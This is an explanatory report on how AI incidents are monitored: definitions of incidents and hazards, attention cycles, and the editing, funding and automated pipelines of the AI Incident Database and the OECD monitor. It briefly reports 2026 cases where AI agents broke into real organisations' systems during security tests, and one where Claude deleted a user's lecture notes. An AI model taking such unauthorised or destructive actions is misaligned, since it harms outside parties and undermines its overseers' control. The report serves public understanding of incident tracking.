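# Keeping continuous watch on AI incidents and misuse between high-profile events

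## What continuous monitoring is and why it depends on public attention

Continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) is the regular collection and publication of information about what AI systems can do, what harm they cause and how people abuse them. Companies, charities, universities and governments all do some of it. Unlike an investigation, which begins after a particular event and ends with a report on it, monitoring continues through the quiet months. The records from those months provide a baseline for detecting later changes.

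Most of this work takes one of three forms. The first is the incident database, a public catalogue of harmful events involving AI, compiled mostly from news and other public reports. A small editorial team runs one, the AI Incident Database, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs another. The OECD's entries are short. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), for example, consists of a few machine-written lines about a Meta model that got into another company's systems during a test, followed by the reason for the event's classification.

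AI companies write misuse reports, also called threat reports, themselves. Suppose a company finds that a ring of fraudsters has been using its chatbot to write to victims in several languages. It closes the accounts and publishes a description of the scheme. Hardly anyone outside the company could have written that report, because the company holds the records of what its users typed. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell how many other schemes the company found and left out.

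Capability tracking means repeatedly measuring what AI models can do, in a way that makes results comparable over time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks hacking skill by setting models challenges inside simulated computer networks and comparing how they perform. Capability tracking is used to warn of harms that have become possible, not to count harms that have occurred.

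### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Anyone who wants to count events needs a rule for what to count. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew up the OECD's working definitions from a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, in their terms, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm must be of one of four sorts:

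- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. The paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a recent $25.6 million financial scam that AI systems helped carry out. The scam was an incident because someone lost the money. If a bank clerk had stopped the payment, it would have been a near miss and therefore a hazard.

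These definitions are broad and count misuse as use, whether or not the user intended it. Hate speech and disinformation fall under rights, and a company's financial losses fall under property. Perset and Aranda reserve the category of serious incident for deaths and comparably grave harm, but they also allow that many small incidents may add up to one. The number of qualifying events in a year must therefore far exceed what any catalogue could hold, and two databases that treat near misses differently will report different totals for the same month without either being wrong.

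Coverage is the share of the events that occur which a monitor records. A coverage gap is a period, a place or a type of harm for which that share drops or falls to nothing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the events in that database are likely to be only a subset of those that happen worldwide. How large a subset nobody can say, because nobody knows the true total. What a reader sees is always a product of two unknowns:

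recorded incidents = incidents that occurred × coverage

If 1,000 incidents occur in each of two months and coverage rises from 5% to 10%, the database shows 50 incidents and then 100. It would show the same figures if incidents had doubled and coverage had stayed at 5%.

The usual way to try to separate these explanations is to normalise the count, dividing it by a measure of overall activity such as the volume of all news about AI. If a database adds 40 incidents in June and 80 in July, while the number of news articles about AI grows from 20,000 to 40,000, the raw count doubles but the normalised rate stays at two per thousand articles. This suggests that the press simply wrote more. But if harm really did double, and journalists wrote twice as much about AI because of it, normalising hides a real rise.

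Reporting lag is the time between an event and its appearance in a monitoring system or public report. It includes the wait for somebody to make the event public and the time the monitor then takes to pick it up. The OECD's monitor runs daily and takes in news events one to four days old, so it adds little to the lag, but the wait for publication can last months.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

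Concern about pollution surged in the United States around 1970, much faster than pollution itself had changed. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) treated this as an example of a general five-stage pattern he called the issue-attention cycle.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse at this point than by the time people took an interest. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic series of events makes the public both alarmed about the problem and confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, partly because the problem grows out of arrangements that benefit millions of people, as smog grows out of driving. Intense interest then declines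 as some people lose heart and others feel threatened or get bored. By this time a newer issue is usually in its own discovery stage. The last stage, the post-problem stage, is a long limbo with occasional revivals of interest. It differs from the first stage because the institutions and programmes that the surge of interest produced "almost always persist".

Downs was writing more about public attitudes than budgets, but his cycle also helps predict when a monitor will struggle to pay its staff. Funders create new bodies during alarmed discovery, and those bodies hire. A two-year grant made then comes up for renewal during the decline, when the funder has another emergency to think about. A monitor that survives spends most of its life in the post-problem stage. Downs's example of survival is the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the 1960s War on Poverty, which still existed and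 had some successful programmes, but on far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have needed. The stage of realising costs matters less to monitoring than to legislation, because monitoring is cheap by comparison. Monitors need sustaining funding, which covers running costs and has no fixed end, but surges of attention tend to bring project funding, which pays for a defined new output.

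Downs based the cycle on his own perception and did not test it. Peters and Hogwood tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, and compared them with poll answers on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in another four it peaked in the following decade. In five areas, including defence and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claims that government responds at the peak or just after it, and that it does not go back to ignoring the problem.

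Peters and Hogwood's study is weaker support for the idea that a monitor, once founded, is safe. They deliberately did not measure activity by budgets or staff numbers, and their count includes abolitions as well as creations. Much of the activity that followed a peak was replacement. In commerce and labour policy, replacements made up 38% of all events in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. A welfare programme can survive being folded into a new agency with a new remit, but a statistical series may not, because its value lies in counting the same things in the same way every year. Decades are also a coarse unit for studying interest that can come and go within months.

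Polling suggests that in the stage of decline, people can stop paying attention to a problem without changing their minds about it. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, reviewed ten years of surveys and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the answers people gave when asked to name the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection held up. This is only partly good news for a monitor, because it is easy to postpone funding for a cause that people support but don't consider urgent.

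### The disclosures of July and August 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out many steps by itself. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had done this during an internal test of their hacking ability. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. AISI, a government tester, published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August. It covers a test of 122 runs, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people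 and organisations.

All three cases happened during security tests, in which testers ran the models without some of the safeguards ordinary customers get. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advised its clients that the cases came from different failures and that treating them as the same would lead to the wrong remedies. They also fall on different sides of the OECD's line. OpenAI and Anthropic reported successful intrusions, which would ordinarily count as incidents. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so its case is closer to a near miss.

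The reaction was fast. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reports that by 6 August advocacy groups had asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee had requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Meta disclosed a similar event on 5 August, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to the company about it. On 10 August, 29 members of the House wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The Trump administration said very little publicly about the two companies' agents.

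The response clearly showed the alarm Downs described, but much less of the euphoria. Signs of his next stage, in which people recognize the sacrifices a solution would require, appeared almost at once, when the president complained that members of Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Intense interest had not obviously declined by the end of September, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, one day after an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that the intrusion figured prominently in the hearing, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. The summer of 2026 therefore illustrates well how attention surges, but offers no evidence yet about how it fades. Not everything that happened in those weeks resulted from the disclosures. A House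 bill that would require developers to report critical incidents appeared at about the same time, but *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cautioned that it might be too soon to credit the intrusion with the bill.

### How attention changes what gets reported

Anthropic's three incidents are the clearest example. The earliest happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed it. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had published. Otherwise, the April incident might never have entered any database. It was reported three to four months after it happened. For AISI, whose agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, the lag was about a week. A chart of these events by publication date shows an outbreak at the end of July, even though the earliest happened in spring.

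Public attention also affects whether companies disclose incidents. Google later confirmed that its models had been involved in similar events in May. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Google had known of them since July and disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Google held that the events did not warrant public disclosure. It may have been right, but with less interest from reporters, the list of known incidents would have been shorter.

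Adding up the entries in the OECD's monitor would also count some things twice. In early August the monitor held a second entry for the Meta event, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), whose summary mentions no damage, whereas the first entry refers to modified systems. User reports to the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with British government funding, nearly doubled to over 300 in July. Later in August, the monitor logged the news story about this rise as a separate event, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

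The intrusions behind the surge did happen, and the searches that followed found real events. But coverage grew at the same time as the activity it was supposed to measure, and it can shrink just as easily. When companies stop searching old logs and reporters stop calling, the count falls, and incidents appear to have become less common.

### How attention changes what gets paid for

Within two weeks, three organisations promised more monitoring. OpenAI said it would strengthen monitoring during internal tests, Anthropic said it would expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, and AISI said it was introducing a system to watch tests as they run. All of this was possible earlier. Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring of its logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with older models and had not revisited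 that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The work became a priority only after a dramatic event, and none of the three statements includes a budget or a duration for it.

Funding prompted by an event tends to go to problems like that event. Security tests at a few leading laboratories will probably get close supervision for some time, but no single event draws the same attention to ordinary AI-assisted fraud. Downs thought the problems most likely to go through his issue-attention cycle were those that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and have no exciting qualities or have lost them. Chatbot fraud fits that description closely, and only steady counting over time will track it.

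Sometimes attention brings no money. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. Congress did little to follow up, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

The two distortions reinforce each other. When a monitor loses an editor because its grant ends, it records fewer incidents the following quarter even if just as many occur. Its published total drops, so journalists have less to write about and the next funder sees what looks like a shrinking problem. The gap also delays detection of any new harm that starts while the post is empty, because the early cases go unrecorded and there is no baseline to compare later ones with.

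## The AI Incident Database: a public catalogue run by a small editorial team

The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm involving AI and files them by event. Anyone can submit an account, and two editors decide what to record. Collection began in 2018, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. The site opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition founded by several large technology companies. It then passed to a new charity, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which advertised for founding staff in March 2022 and had held its first all-hands meeting by that July, according to posts on the database's blog. The Collaborative still runs the database, whose numbering had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026.

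No one is required to report incidents to the database. The editors work from news stories, court papers, regulators' notices and company statements, and do not try to verify every allegation. The database's design draws partly on the CVE programme in software security, which gives each known flaw a number that everyone can cite. Other projects reuse the data. One uses language models to sort the reports into categories, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

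### From a submitted report to an incident ID

Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and Sean McGregor, the founder and executive director, wrote the database's rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). They distinguish a report, which is a source document, from an incident ID, which is a numbered entry where an editor summarises one event in about 500 characters. An incident ID can have any number of reports attached.

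For example, a recent entry covers a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial with passengers. The city posted a notice explaining that the bus had detected a large oncoming vehicle and swerved left to avoid it. No one was injured, and the city gave the cause as unknown.

The submitter of such a notice fills in a form with its web address, original title, author, dates and full text, and marks it as an incident or an issue, the database's term for a hazard or concern without an event that qualifies as an incident. Editors may remove menus and advertisements but may not reword the source, because they treat the copy as evidence.

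An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and that no existing ID covers the same event. The editor also decides whether AI was implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The Toyooka notice meets these criteria because the driving system steered the bus into the wall, and a collision normally qualifies even when nobody gets hurt. It qualifies even though the cause is unknown, since a system can be implicated without being solely responsible.

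Next the editor writes the entry. The city's headline announced a suspension of service, but the editors' title for Incident 1825 names the bus, the wall and the country so that readers who never saw the notice can follow it. The title omits words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly", which the editors use for contested events, because the city had acknowledged the collision. Other fields list the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. If the city later publishes a cause, that document becomes a second report under the same number.

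The database gives incident IDs to near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. For example, it would include a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment. It usually leaves out a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed and nothing outside the system had to intervene. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to exclude chatbot outages, errors that never leave a test environment, and security demonstrations that no attacker has used.

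### Unclear dates, repeated events and harms to society

Many events don't fit these forms well. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents to find those that were hard to handle with the database's editing method.

One difficulty for the editors is dating incidents. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the faulty components entered the decision process, and the harm had no clear end either, since many of the children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues also found it hard to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

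Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for dating an incident. The date of the harmful event comes first, then the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode. If neither is known, editors may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the source. This makes entries consistent, but a monthly chart of the dates would still look more precise than the data are. Of the 148 new entries listed in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026), two are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a stand-in for a year, and four have no date.

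Repeated events are harder to catalogue. If a chatbot with 100 million users gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000, that is 1,000 events, nearly all alike and nearly all unreported. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a lighter record, the variant, for a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. Editors may still create a new incident ID when recording an event as a variant would hide something important.

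An incident ID does not represent a fixed amount of harm. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Incidents 1477 and 1478 each concern scammers who used AI-generated images of one missing dog in Florida to ask its owners to pay a fake vet's bill. Counting IDs gives the two Florida scams together twice the weight of the Taiwanese one.

Some harms affect society without measurably affecting any particular person. Incident 348 records that YouTube's recommendations allegedly pushed videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election, though it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues wrote that the editors index such cases anyway, while conceding that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The 2026 rules appear narrower. Editors now record a source as an issue,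 rather than an incident, if it reports only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity without identifiable events. This keeps the incident list cleaner, but it also means that harms spread too thinly for any victim to notice are among the least likely to get an incident ID.

Better editing cannot remove all the uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues point out that device logs may be missing or destroyed, and that even the developer may not know how a customer had configured a system. They expect such gaps to remain even where the law requires reporting. To reflect this uncertainty, one of the database's classification schemes labels each technical cause as known or potential. But labelling takes time. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, that scheme covered 188 incidents and another, for types of harm, covered 214, each little more than a quarter of the collection.

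### Four years of roundups and a gap in 2023

The editors add entries as they finish them and summarize recent ones in a newsletter called the roundup. Its posting dates on the blog show how regularly it has appeared.

| Months covered | Roundups | Interval | Days from end of period to posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2022 | 1 | two months | 12 |
| September 2022–April 2023 | 8 | monthly | 14–28 |
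| May–June 2023 | 1 | two months | 18 |
| July–December 2023 | 0 | none | none |
| January–July 2024 | 7 | monthly | 5–12 |
| August 2024–July 2025 | 6 | two months | 2–16 |
| August 2025–October 2026 | 5 | three months | 2–11 |

The roundups now come out less often but more promptly. Since the start of 2024, every one has appeared within 16 days of the end of the period it covers.

The database has meanwhile been adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) gives the range of numbers for August to October 2025, and the next roundup (Atherton, 2026) gives the range for November 2025 to January 2026. The range for February to April 2026 is inferred from the neighbouring ranges, and the last row uses the number at the top of the database's home page in mid-November.

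| Period | Incident IDs | New IDs | New IDs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | about 60 |

The newsletter went quarterly while the number of entries rose, so its frequency is a poor guide to how much editing is going on. No issue of *AI Incident Roundup* came out between 18 July 2023 (Schwartz and Lam, 2023) and 8 February 2024 (Schwartz, 2024), but that gap doesn't show whether the editors also stopped adding incidents.

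The incident numbers give a partial answer. *Résumé de l'incident d'IA : 23 mai-juin*, the French version of the last newsletter issue before the gap, already mentions Incident 545. Paeth and colleagues cite Incident 761, which they accessed in August 2024. That makes about 216 new IDs in 13 months, or 17 a month, half the rate of late 2025. The numbers don't show whether the editors added incidents slowly throughout, or stopped until February and then added about 36 a month, a pace they have since sustained for long periods.

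Other evidence suggests that work fell behind but did not stop. The blog had no posts between 19 July 2023 and 9 January 2024, when Atherton published a survey of 2023 incidents involving deepfakes and child safety, so somebody had been following events. Atherton (2024), in the May *AI Incident Roundup*, said the editors were working through a backlog while keeping up with new cases, and Atherton (2024), in the June *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that this was continuing. A backlog alone does not prove a stoppage, since McGregor and colleagues had complained of one in 2022, when their review queue filled up with issues that did not qualify as incidents. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, mentions data from 124 incidents in connection with 2023. If those are the year's additions, they average about ten a month, but the summary does not show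 how they were spread across the year. Most likely, work slowed markedly and the editors later made up part of the shortfall. Comparing public snapshots of the database from July 2023 and February 2024 would settle the matter.

A change of staff is a plausible cause of the gap in the roundups, though no source confirms it. In May 2023, Atherton, Janet Schwartz, Khoa Lam and Kate Perkins signed a post about the editors' work. The AI Incident Database's staff page now names Atherton and McGregor as incident editors and lists the other three signatories as past contributors. Lam was credited on roundups before the gap but not after it, and Atherton has written every issue since March 2024.

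The Collaborative announced its partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science non-profit UL Research Institutes, on 20 February 2024. The roundups had resumed twelve days earlier, so the partnership came too late to explain their return, although the two sides may have been talking for some time. According to UL Research Institutes, the institute took over development of the database's code, while the Collaborative remained responsible for the data. The staff page lists four engineers from the institute. The arrangement relieved the charity of a large technical job, but it did not replace the editors who had left.

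Very few people still do most of the editing. An undated leaderboard on the staff page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and Lam, the next named person, with 93. Atherton's total is about half even of the 1,828 incident IDs recorded as of November 2026. Atherton also teaches English at Georgetown University. If Atherton fell ill or changed jobs, coverage could therefore drop by more than any change in the number of harms would cause.

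### How long an event takes to appear

The home page shows a date next to each new report, apparently the day it was entered. The Toyooka bus report is dated 14 November, five days after the collision. The city published its notice at once, so the whole delay came between publication and entry.

The Taiwanese scam took much longer. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026, and the news agency's story entered the database on 14 November, 73 days later. For anyone trying to detect a new kind of fraud early, the delay was longer still. According to the indictment, the ring began creating dating profiles in 2022, so the scheme ran for roughly four years before there was a public account that the editors could have filed.

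These two cases do not represent the collection. The roundup for May to July 2026 gives a wider view, with dates for 144 of its 148 entries. Only 56 of those events (39%) happened in those three months. Another 35 happened between January and April 2026, and 53 (37%) happened in 2025 or earlier. The oldest include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition.

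Prominent incidents seem to enter the database sooner. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, by the editors' dating, and the intrusion had its own ID, 1604, before the end of the month. An elderly Malaysian couple's three-hour drive to a cable car that existed only in an AI-generated video took much longer to appear. It happened on 30 June 2025 and is Incident 1634 on the AI Incident Database's *tourists* page. The numbering had reached only 1618 by the end of July 2026, so the entry came at least 13 months after the event. The story had not gone unnoticed, as the entry has ten reports attached.

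Anyone using the database to watch for new harms should therefore treat the most recent months as incomplete. Counts for spring 2026 were still rising that summer and will probably keep rising for a year or more.

### The Kosovo search

In the summer of 2026 Atherton came across reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around an election in Kosovo. Atherton then looked more closely at the local press and searched for earlier cases that outlets abroad had ignored. The roundup lists 15 entries about Kosovo. They include fake airport scenes of voters arriving from abroad to support or oppose Albin Kurti, one of the country's leaders, and TikTok videos made to look like election news. Another entry covers scammers who impersonated the public broadcaster and one of its journalists to sell a supposed cure for joint pain.

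Six of the 15 events date from 2025. The earliest is a fake video from 26 August of that year. Its ID follows one for an event of 31 May 2026, so it was missing for at least nine months. Kosovo's media had published the stories in the meantime, but no editor was looking there, and readers could not have detected the gap from the database's totals.

The Kosovo search changed the statistics. The roundup puts 25 of its 148 entries, or 17%, under political and civic influence, and 14 of those are from Kosovo. Without the 15 entries the search added, the share would have been 11 of 133, about 8%. Those 15 entries also make up more than a third of the increase of 39 over the previous quarter. A reader who treated the table of new IDs as a measure of harm would conclude that political deepfakes had surged, but a good part of the increase came from one editor's reading.

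Clusters in the roundup, whether by country or by company, partly reflect what the editors researched and processed in those months, and Atherton warns that they do not measure how often harm occurred. The same caution applies to a run of robotaxi entries in the batch, some of them more than a year old. Atherton and McGregor expect the collection to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English, and they tell researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a country has had no incidents. They ask editors to search local outlets and other languages when they can.

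Dividing by the volume of AI news does little to correct this. In the Kosovo case, the count jumped because the editors' effort changed. The articles had existed for months, so the divisor would have stayed the same. A usable correction would need a record of how many hours the editors spent searching, and where.

Still, the Kosovo search is the strongest argument for having human editors. A news-scanning program can process articles faster, but it will not re-examine one small country unless someone sets it to. Such searches depend on an editor having the time and curiosity, however, and most countries of Kosovo's size have probably not had one.

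### Income, staff and the sponsorship trial

Traffic to the site grew faster than its funding. In January, McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that hosting costs had spiked in December 2025, when use exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In November alone, the site had sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database. McGregor suspected that some of the users were AI agents. More than 400,000 people had used the site in 2025.

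An outsider cannot work out from the Collaborative's tax filings what the database spends or how many people it pays. Cause IQ's summary for 2023 lists no revenue, expenses or employees, and no pay for officers. Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, a directory page that reproduces text from the charity's filings, includes a note that all expenses go through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and spends money on behalf of a smaller one. The sponsor is the Players Philanthropy Fund, whose *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 describes its business as handling charitable money for professional athletes, celebrities and other donors.

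Two grants are on record. The Waking Up Foundation gave $550,000. Granted AI dates that grant to 2022, the year the Collaborative hired its first staff. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended another $100,000. The timing of the 2023 slowdown would fit a grant running low, but that is a guess.

McGregor does not believe that philanthropic money suits maintenance, and invited readers to get in touch if this was wrong. The record only partly supports this view. Both grants were explicitly for maintaining the database, so foundations have been willing to pay for upkeep at least once. But a maintainer needs them to fund the same work again every few years. Foundations more often want to fund new projects, and a database that has run for eight years is hard to present as one.

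The Collaborative has therefore turned to governance, risk and compliance firms, which help companies meet rules and manage risks. In January 2026 it launched a one-year trial with a limited number of independent AI safety and compliance organisations, led by a company called Trustible. Sponsors get direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, and joint branding opportunities. Some of these firms already profit from the site's name. McGregor noted that the first page of Google results for the database's address was full of companies that had bought advertisements on that search, and suggested that they sponsor the database directly.

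### Sponsors' interests and the alternatives

A long, credible list of AI failures helps compliance firms sell their services, so they have little reason to want harms hidden. AI developers would be worse sponsors, because the database has a field that names alleged developers. But a compliance firm's customers may be listed as deployers, and the firm might prefer gentler wording for them.

Influence over single entries is the easier risk to control, because the reports are public and anyone can compare a title with its sources. Influence over what the editors look for would be much harder to see. A sponsor with direct input could ask for more cases about hiring software or corporate chatbots, which its clients worry about. That would leave the editors less time for cases such as Kosovo, which compliance customers are unlikely to pay for. Since clusters in the data already reflect the editors'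 choices, an outsider could not tell a sponsor's preference from an editor's interest. Early access is a smaller problem. It delays access for everyone else, which matters more if the delay lasts weeks rather than hours.

The other sources of money that McGregor lists also have faults. Government support could last for decades, but governments are among the alleged wrongdoers. The batch from May to July 2026 alone has entries on a deadly US strike on an Iranian school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system, a State Department map that mislabelled African countries, and wrongful arrests by police in Maryland and Florida. Charging for access would leave the editors free to choose their subjects, but it would shut out most readers and projects such as MIT's tracker. Donations from users would come with the fewest conditions, but if one in a thousand of last year's 400,000 users gave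 $50, the $20,000 total would not pay for an editor.

UL Research Institutes has kept the software going since 2024 through in-kind support, which has also created a dependence. The staff page lists McGregor as both a director at the institute and executive director of the database. Kristian Hammond, one of the Collaborative's three voting board members, founded a research centre that Underwriters Laboratories funds. A change of priorities at one organisation could therefore affect the code, the management and the board together, though none of this suggests interference.

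Several small compliance sponsors seem a reasonable choice, better than a single large one and much better than AI developers. The Collaborative could reduce the risk of sponsor influence with little effort by publishing what each sponsor asks for and reserving a fixed share of editing time for searches that no sponsor requested. The larger weakness is that the deal is short. McGregor wants sustained funding, but the one-year trial that began in early 2026 comes up for renewal in early 2027, when the editors will be asking for money again.

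## The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker: automated monitoring from the news

The OECD designed its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to run without editors, whereas the AI Incident Database slows down when an editor leaves. Software collects news stories about AI every day, and language models pick out those that describe an incident or a hazard, then write the entries. In mid-November 2026 the monitor held about 19,000 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

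Researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana developed the system with the OECD. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues presented its first results in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (2024). Since November 2024, the system has used large language models instead of older machine-learning classifiers.

### From a news story to an entry

One entry, dated 12 November 2026, concerns South Korea's 63rd tax accountant exam. After a candidate scored unusually high, allegations followed that the candidate had help from AI-enabled smart glasses. The OECD's published method explains how a model writes such entries.

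The OECD monitor gets its articles from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a cluster called an event. The monitor takes only the events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 of these events a day.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. GPT-4o, a larger model, reads the remaining summaries and labels each one an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The two models then filter and label the individual articles in the same way, using the article text. The most common label among the articles replaces the event's label. If an event is first labeled an incident but two of its three articles are labeled hazards, it becomes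 a hazard. If none of its articles qualifies as either, the event is dropped. The Korean exam story ended up as a hazard. According to the machine-written explanation under the entry, the allegations were unconfirmed and investigations were continuing.

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the country, the industry, the kind of harm, its severity and the people affected. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet. The software chooses them by each outlet's ranking in its own country, so a leading Korean paper can count for as much as a leading American one.

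In the last step, the software checks for duplicates. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of existing entries using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two summaries mean much the same thing. It then passes the ten closest matches to o3-mini, which decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. This step seems to have failed for the Korean exam, because another entry with the same date covers suspected smart-glasses cheating in the tax accountant and law school exams.

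In early December 2026 the OECD's description of the method still named these three models, which OpenAI released in 2024 and January 2025. Part of that description is probably out of date, because it gives three possible labels, while the explanations under recent entries also refer to "complementary information" and "beneficial use". The instructions have evidently changed, and an extra category can lower the count of incidents even if just as many occur.

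### How errors and hazards affect the total

Sorting mistakes matter because few AI stories describe an incident or hazard. If 10 of a day's 1,000 events were genuine and the models wrongly accepted 1% of the rest, the monitor would gain about as many false entries as true ones. With 30 genuine events, about a quarter of the entries would still be false. Checking each article probably removes many such errors, but the OECD gives no error rates in its description of the method, and it does not independently verify the news reports. Wrongly rejected events are harder to find, because GPT-4o processes only what GPT-4o mini accepts. A few people could estimate both error rates by reading several hundred randomly chosen events, including rejected ones.

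The OECD's broad definition of a hazard probably inflates the total more than sorting mistakes do. Eight of 17 entries dated 12 November on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are hazards. They include a Munich company raising $30 million to develop software for military drones, the unveiling of an Israeli cruise missile, and a speech in which a Federal Reserve governor warned about jobs. These stories fit the definition because harm could plausibly follow, but nothing nearly went wrong in any of them, and actual near misses get the same label. Anyone who uses the monitor to follow harm should look only at incidents, though these also vary widely in severity. In one, North Korean hackers used deepfake video to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency. In another, Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered.

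### What a daily run secures and what it misses

Reviewing one day's 1,000 events at five minutes each would take 83 hours, slightly more than ten people could manage working eight hours a day, weekends included. The software processes them every day and applies the same rules in a quiet week as in the week after the Hugging Face intrusion. The series continues when an editor resigns or the grant for an editor's salary runs out, and a story normally reaches the monitor within four days.

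Regular updates do not guarantee steady coverage, however. If newspapers lose interest in AI fraud, the monitor records less of it, even when it is working correctly. If a fraud victim is too ashamed to go to the police, there is no article to classify. The monitor may also miss a story about a faulty benefits system if Event Registry does not tag it as being about AI. The OECD wants to add submissions from the public, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would catch some of these cases. As of early December 2026, it was still developing the submission process.

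The monitor also handles later developments in a case poorly. The software adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be "misclassified as a separate event". If investigators confirm the Korean cheating in January, the reports will probably create a new incident, and the November entry will remain a hazard. An editor at the AI Incident Database would attach the new report to the existing incident number.

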